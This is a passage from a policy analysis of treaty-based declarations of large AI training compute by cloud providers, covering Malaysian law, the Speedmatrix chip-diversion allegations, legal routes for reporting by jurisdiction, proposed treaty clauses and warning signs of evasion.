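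Malaysian providers would find it harder than American ones to challenge such a statute. Malaysia's constitution does not list a right to privacy, and courts have read one into the right to life and personal liberty only in limited circumstances, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). A company would struggle to rely on a right derived that way.

#### The Speedmatrix case

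In November 2026 the Malaysian government faced questions about allegations that Speedmatrix, the local arm of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Megaspeed says it takes its duties under US export law extremely seriously. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the conglomerate YTL.

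The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November that he could not see which law would allow an investigation if such companies bought chips for their own use in data centers (Reuters, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Twelve days later, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. In response, the ministry had operators told not to host or serve them (Mustaffa, *Sudden chill amid a boom*, 2026).

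If the New York Times is right, a declaration by YTL would have named Speedmatrix and not Alibaba. A treaty can close this gap by extending the duty to declare to anyone who passes on rented computing power or runs chips for another company.

#### The law Malaysia is considering

Malaysia may soon collect part of the information a declaration needs. It is considering a law under which companies that plan to build data centers would disclose the operators, the locations and the number of AI chips they bring in, Reuters reports. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* says they would also disclose power consumption, but warns that chips' actual power draw varies and that the plan lacks physical audits.

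None of these fields identifies a tenant. If Parliament added fields for the tenant, its ultimate parent and the computing power it used, the law would provide the first step of Route C. Malaysia has a precedent in its Chemical Weapons Convention Act 2005 and a motive in pressure from Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department will consider import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule. Johari has already said that Malaysian operators should comply with the new American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

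### What the providers could report today

The table gives the answer for each tenant and then the deciding rule. "Disputed" marks a point on which lawyers could reasonably disagree.

| Tenant | Route A: foreign government | Route B: international organisation | Route C: national authority, then verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German company, Dublin** | With the tenant's consent: Data Act, Article 32 (disputed) | With the tenant's consent: Trade Secrets Directive | With the tenant's consent, since no Irish law requires the report: Trade Secrets Directive |
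| **American developer, Virginia** | Yes, if the contract allows it: Stored Communications Act (disputed) | Yes, if the contract allows it: Stored Communications Act (disputed) | Only with the tenant's consent: Stored Communications Act |
| **Hangzhou company's subsidiary, Johor** | With the tenant's consent, unless China has found the US demand improper: Decree 835 (disputed) | With the tenant's consent: contract and duty of confidence | With the tenant's consent, since no Malaysian law requires the report: contract and duty of confidence |
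| **Chinese developer, China** | Only with official approval: Data Security Law, Article 36 | In practice, only with official approval: Data Security Law, Article 36 (disputed) | Doubtful without a statute: Cybersecurity Law's duty to keep user information secret (disputed) |
| **Defence ministry** | No: state secrecy law | No: state secrecy law | Only if the ministry's government agrees: state secrecy law |

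Every "yes" here is voluntary, because no law in force compels any of these providers to file a routine declaration.

In Virginia, the dispute is over what Congress's 2018 exception for foreign governments implies. Route B adds a dispute over whether a copy that reaches Washington counts as a disclosure to the US government.

In Dublin, the dispute is about whether Article 32 covers a provider's own usage records. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on the confidentiality clause and trade secrets law. Consent would largely settle both questions. If the verifier were the US government instead of China's, the American provider would also have to consider the Stored Communications Act, which the same signed consent could cover.

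BIS would probably learn the Johor tenant's name from the provider's licence application anyway. But the tenant's signature would not protect the provider if China's Ministry of Justice had already found the American rule improper.

### The same records under a treaty

Now suppose that the United States, China, Malaysia, the EU and the defence ministry's state have all joined a treaty on declarations and passed statutes to implement it.

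| Tenant | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German company, Dublin** | Yes: treaty recognised under Article 32 of the Data Act | Yes: Irish or EU implementing law | Yes: Irish or EU implementing law |
| **American developer, Virginia** | Yes, if the provider can object first: Fourth Amendment (disputed) | Yes, if the provider can object first: Fourth Amendment (disputed) | Yes, with the same right to object: new exception to the Stored Communications Act, and Fourth Amendment (disputed) |
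| **Hangzhou company's subsidiary, Johor** | Yes, for the listed fields: Malaysian implementing law. For any others: Decree 835 (disputed) | Yes: Malaysian implementing law | Yes: Malaysian implementing law |
| **Chinese developer, China** | Yes, with standing approval: Data Security Law, Article 36 | Yes, with standing approval or by inspection in China: rules on important data | Yes: Chinese implementing law |
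| **Defence ministry** | No: the treaty's national security clause | Only an entry with its fields blacked out: national security clause (disputed) | Only an entry with its fields blacked out: national security clause (disputed) |

For the American developer, the dispute is about how closely a declaration resembles the bank reports that the Supreme Court accepted in 1974. No court has ruled on declarations by cloud companies.

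If China stayed outside the treaty, the Chinese developer's record would again need case-by-case approval. The Johor record would be easier to obtain through the Malaysian authority than through a direct report to Washington, which would still carry a risk under Decree 835.

A treaty changes least for the defence ministry. Governments will disagree about which fields they may black out, and a government allowed to black out every field can hide any job by calling it military.

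### The clauses and who must enact them

| Clause | Obstacle it removes | Who must enact it |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to report** a fixed list of fields above the threshold | Missing legal basis in the EU; contracts and trade secrets law that allow only disclosures the law requires | Each member's legislature; in the EU, either the EU or the member state |
| **Exception to the Stored Communications Act**, with a power to demand the listed fields | Ban on giving customer records to American authorities | US Congress |
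| **Standing approval under Chinese law**, with a deadline for secrecy objections | Separate approval for each report; risk that officials later call a record secret | China's legislature and State Council |
| **Limits on purpose and storage time** | Missing safeguards for transfers of personal data from the EU; weaker American argument for reports without a warrant | The treaty, repeated in each statute |
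| **Ban on onward sharing** | EU limits on passing personal data to other governments; use of declarations for export controls | The treaty for the verifier; each legislature for its own agencies |
| **Secrecy duties and liability for the verifier's staff** | Immunity, which leaves tenants without a remedy for leaks | The treaty for waivers of immunity and compensation; each legislature for criminal penalties |
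| **Immunity for providers** that report in good faith | Claims for breach of contract or confidence | Each member's legislature |
| **Notice to tenants**, once in the contract and again after an inquiry | Duties to notify under the Data Act, data protection law and contracts | Each member's legislature; providers add it to their contracts |
| **Route for classified tenants** | State secrecy laws | The treaty for the rules; each government for the office that applies them |
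| **Review by a court or regulator** before any penalty | Fourth Amendment; EU right to challenge an order | Each member's legislature |

The treaty should list the fields in one annex that every country's statute uses. Irish, American and Chinese law would each authorise reporting only the fields in the annex, so a field that one country adds on its own could be unlawful to report in another. Adding a field later would also require new legislation in several countries, and the treaty should give members perhaps a year to pass it.

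The duty to report could read:

> Within 30 days of the end of each half-year, a provider shall report the information in Annex 1 on every tenant whose worldwide use exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It shall report each site's share to the authority of the state where the chips are. "Provider" includes anyone who passes on rented computing power or operates chips for another.

The ban on onward sharing will be the hardest clause to keep. Malaysian operators were advised to stop serving Megaspeed as soon as Washington blacklisted it. If officials could build a blacklist from treaty declarations, every tenant with a Chinese parent would have a reason to hide that parent. Congress should give cloud declarations to an office other than BIS, because an official who has read a tenant's record cannot forget it when reviewing a licence application.

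Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A treaty could apply this requirement to its own penalties, so that no single member could impose one based on a suspicious record.

For classified tenants, the treaty could limit how much computation each member may withhold. A limit of 10^26 FLOP a year would cover three jobs the size of the specimen. The government would have to report the total for its withheld entries even if it blacked out everything else. Inspectors could then compare that total with the unexplained capacity at its sites. Governments with large military AI programs would resist any such limit, and a government that lied about the total might not be caught.

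The first declarations should be due only after the members with the most chips have enacted their statutes. If American providers began to report in January while China was still drafting its approval rules, the United States would be showing its records to a rival and getting nothing back.

### A tiered declaration

The verifier needs only some of the fields at the start, so the table divides the specimen record into a routine declaration, a fuller file that stays with the national authority, and material the verifier receives only after challenging an entry.

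| Entry | Verifier sees twice a year | National authority keeps | Released on a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's legal name | A code | The name | The name |
| Ultimate parent | Nothing beyond the code, which stands for the parent | The parent's name and the tenant's signed statement | The name and proof of ownership |
| Contact person | Nothing | A general mailbox | A named person, if inspectors need an interview |
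| Email and IP addresses | Nothing | Nothing; the provider keeps them | Addresses relevant to the inquiry |
| Means of payment | Nothing | Type of payment | Records showing who paid |
| Site | The site | The site | Access for inspectors |
| Chip count | Number and model | Number and model | Invoices and meter readings |
| Dates | Starting month and number of days | Exact dates | Exact dates |
| Estimated FLOP | Total under the treaty's formula | The figures behind it | A recalculation from the provider's books |
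| Type of workload | Tenant's statement, or "unknown" | The same | Tenant's answers about what it trained |

Each provider would also report one total for all tenants below the threshold and one for idle chips, so that the verifier can account for the whole site.

For the German company, the verifier would see a code, the Dublin site, 16,000 chips, a March start date, a 60-day duration and a total of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Johor job would appear under the Hangzhou parent's code, as would any job the parent's other subsidiaries ran elsewhere. Other member governments would see only the inspectors' findings.

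The routine tier contains no personal data unless an individual owns the tenant, in which case the code needs the GDPR's safeguards. It still contains trade secrets, and the site and chip count may be important data in China, so the secrecy clauses must protect this tier too.

A challenge releases records about one tenant and never the whole customer list. It also doesn't open the tenant's code, data or model weights.

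The treaty would also need to require governments to answer challenges by a deadline. Teoh reports that the Singapore authorities complained they "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. The two governments are on good terms, and each had its own reasons to trace the chips. Cooperation between rivals would probably be slower.

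### Signs that the system is failing

**Blanket secrecy claims** would show up first in the declarations. The verifier should track the share of each member's computation covered by withheld entries, not the number of those entries, since one withheld job of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP involves more computation than three jobs just above the threshold combined. Other warning signs would be identical reasons on every withheld entry and a sudden increase in military tenants after the treaty takes effect.

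**Tenants may move to non-member states.** A Shanghai-based source told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new American rules. Some of that demand could reappear in countries that require less disclosure. The verifier would see declared computation stop growing in member states while chip shipments to other countries rose. Baker and colleagues suggest satellite images and public information as supplementary evidence, which could help locate new data centers.

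Inspectors should look at metered electricity use, because electricity contracts are a poor guide to such a move. According to the minister, Malaysia's 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, while the industry's estimate of capacity is 1.4 gigawatts. Mustaffa's source explained that operators reserve power long before they have customers, partly to fix the price.

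Members could respond by requiring providers headquartered in their territory to report jobs at sites abroad. That would bring back the conflicts of Route A, since the host country would not have agreed to anything.

**Shell companies** are hard to spot individually. Nine of them using 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP each would stay below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and together hide 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for nearly two and a half specimen jobs. Their computing would still count towards the provider's total for small tenants, so a jump in that total is worth investigating. Other warning signs are a new company with no products that rents thousands of chips, a tenant whose bill someone else pays, and several tenants with the same director.

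**Leaks** may be the last problem anyone notices, because a rival that learns a tenant's plans will not say where it got them. The tiers make a leak easier to trace because the verifier's routine file gives only a job's starting month. If a newspaper prints the exact dates of a job that nobody has challenged, the source was probably the national authority, the provider or the tenant.
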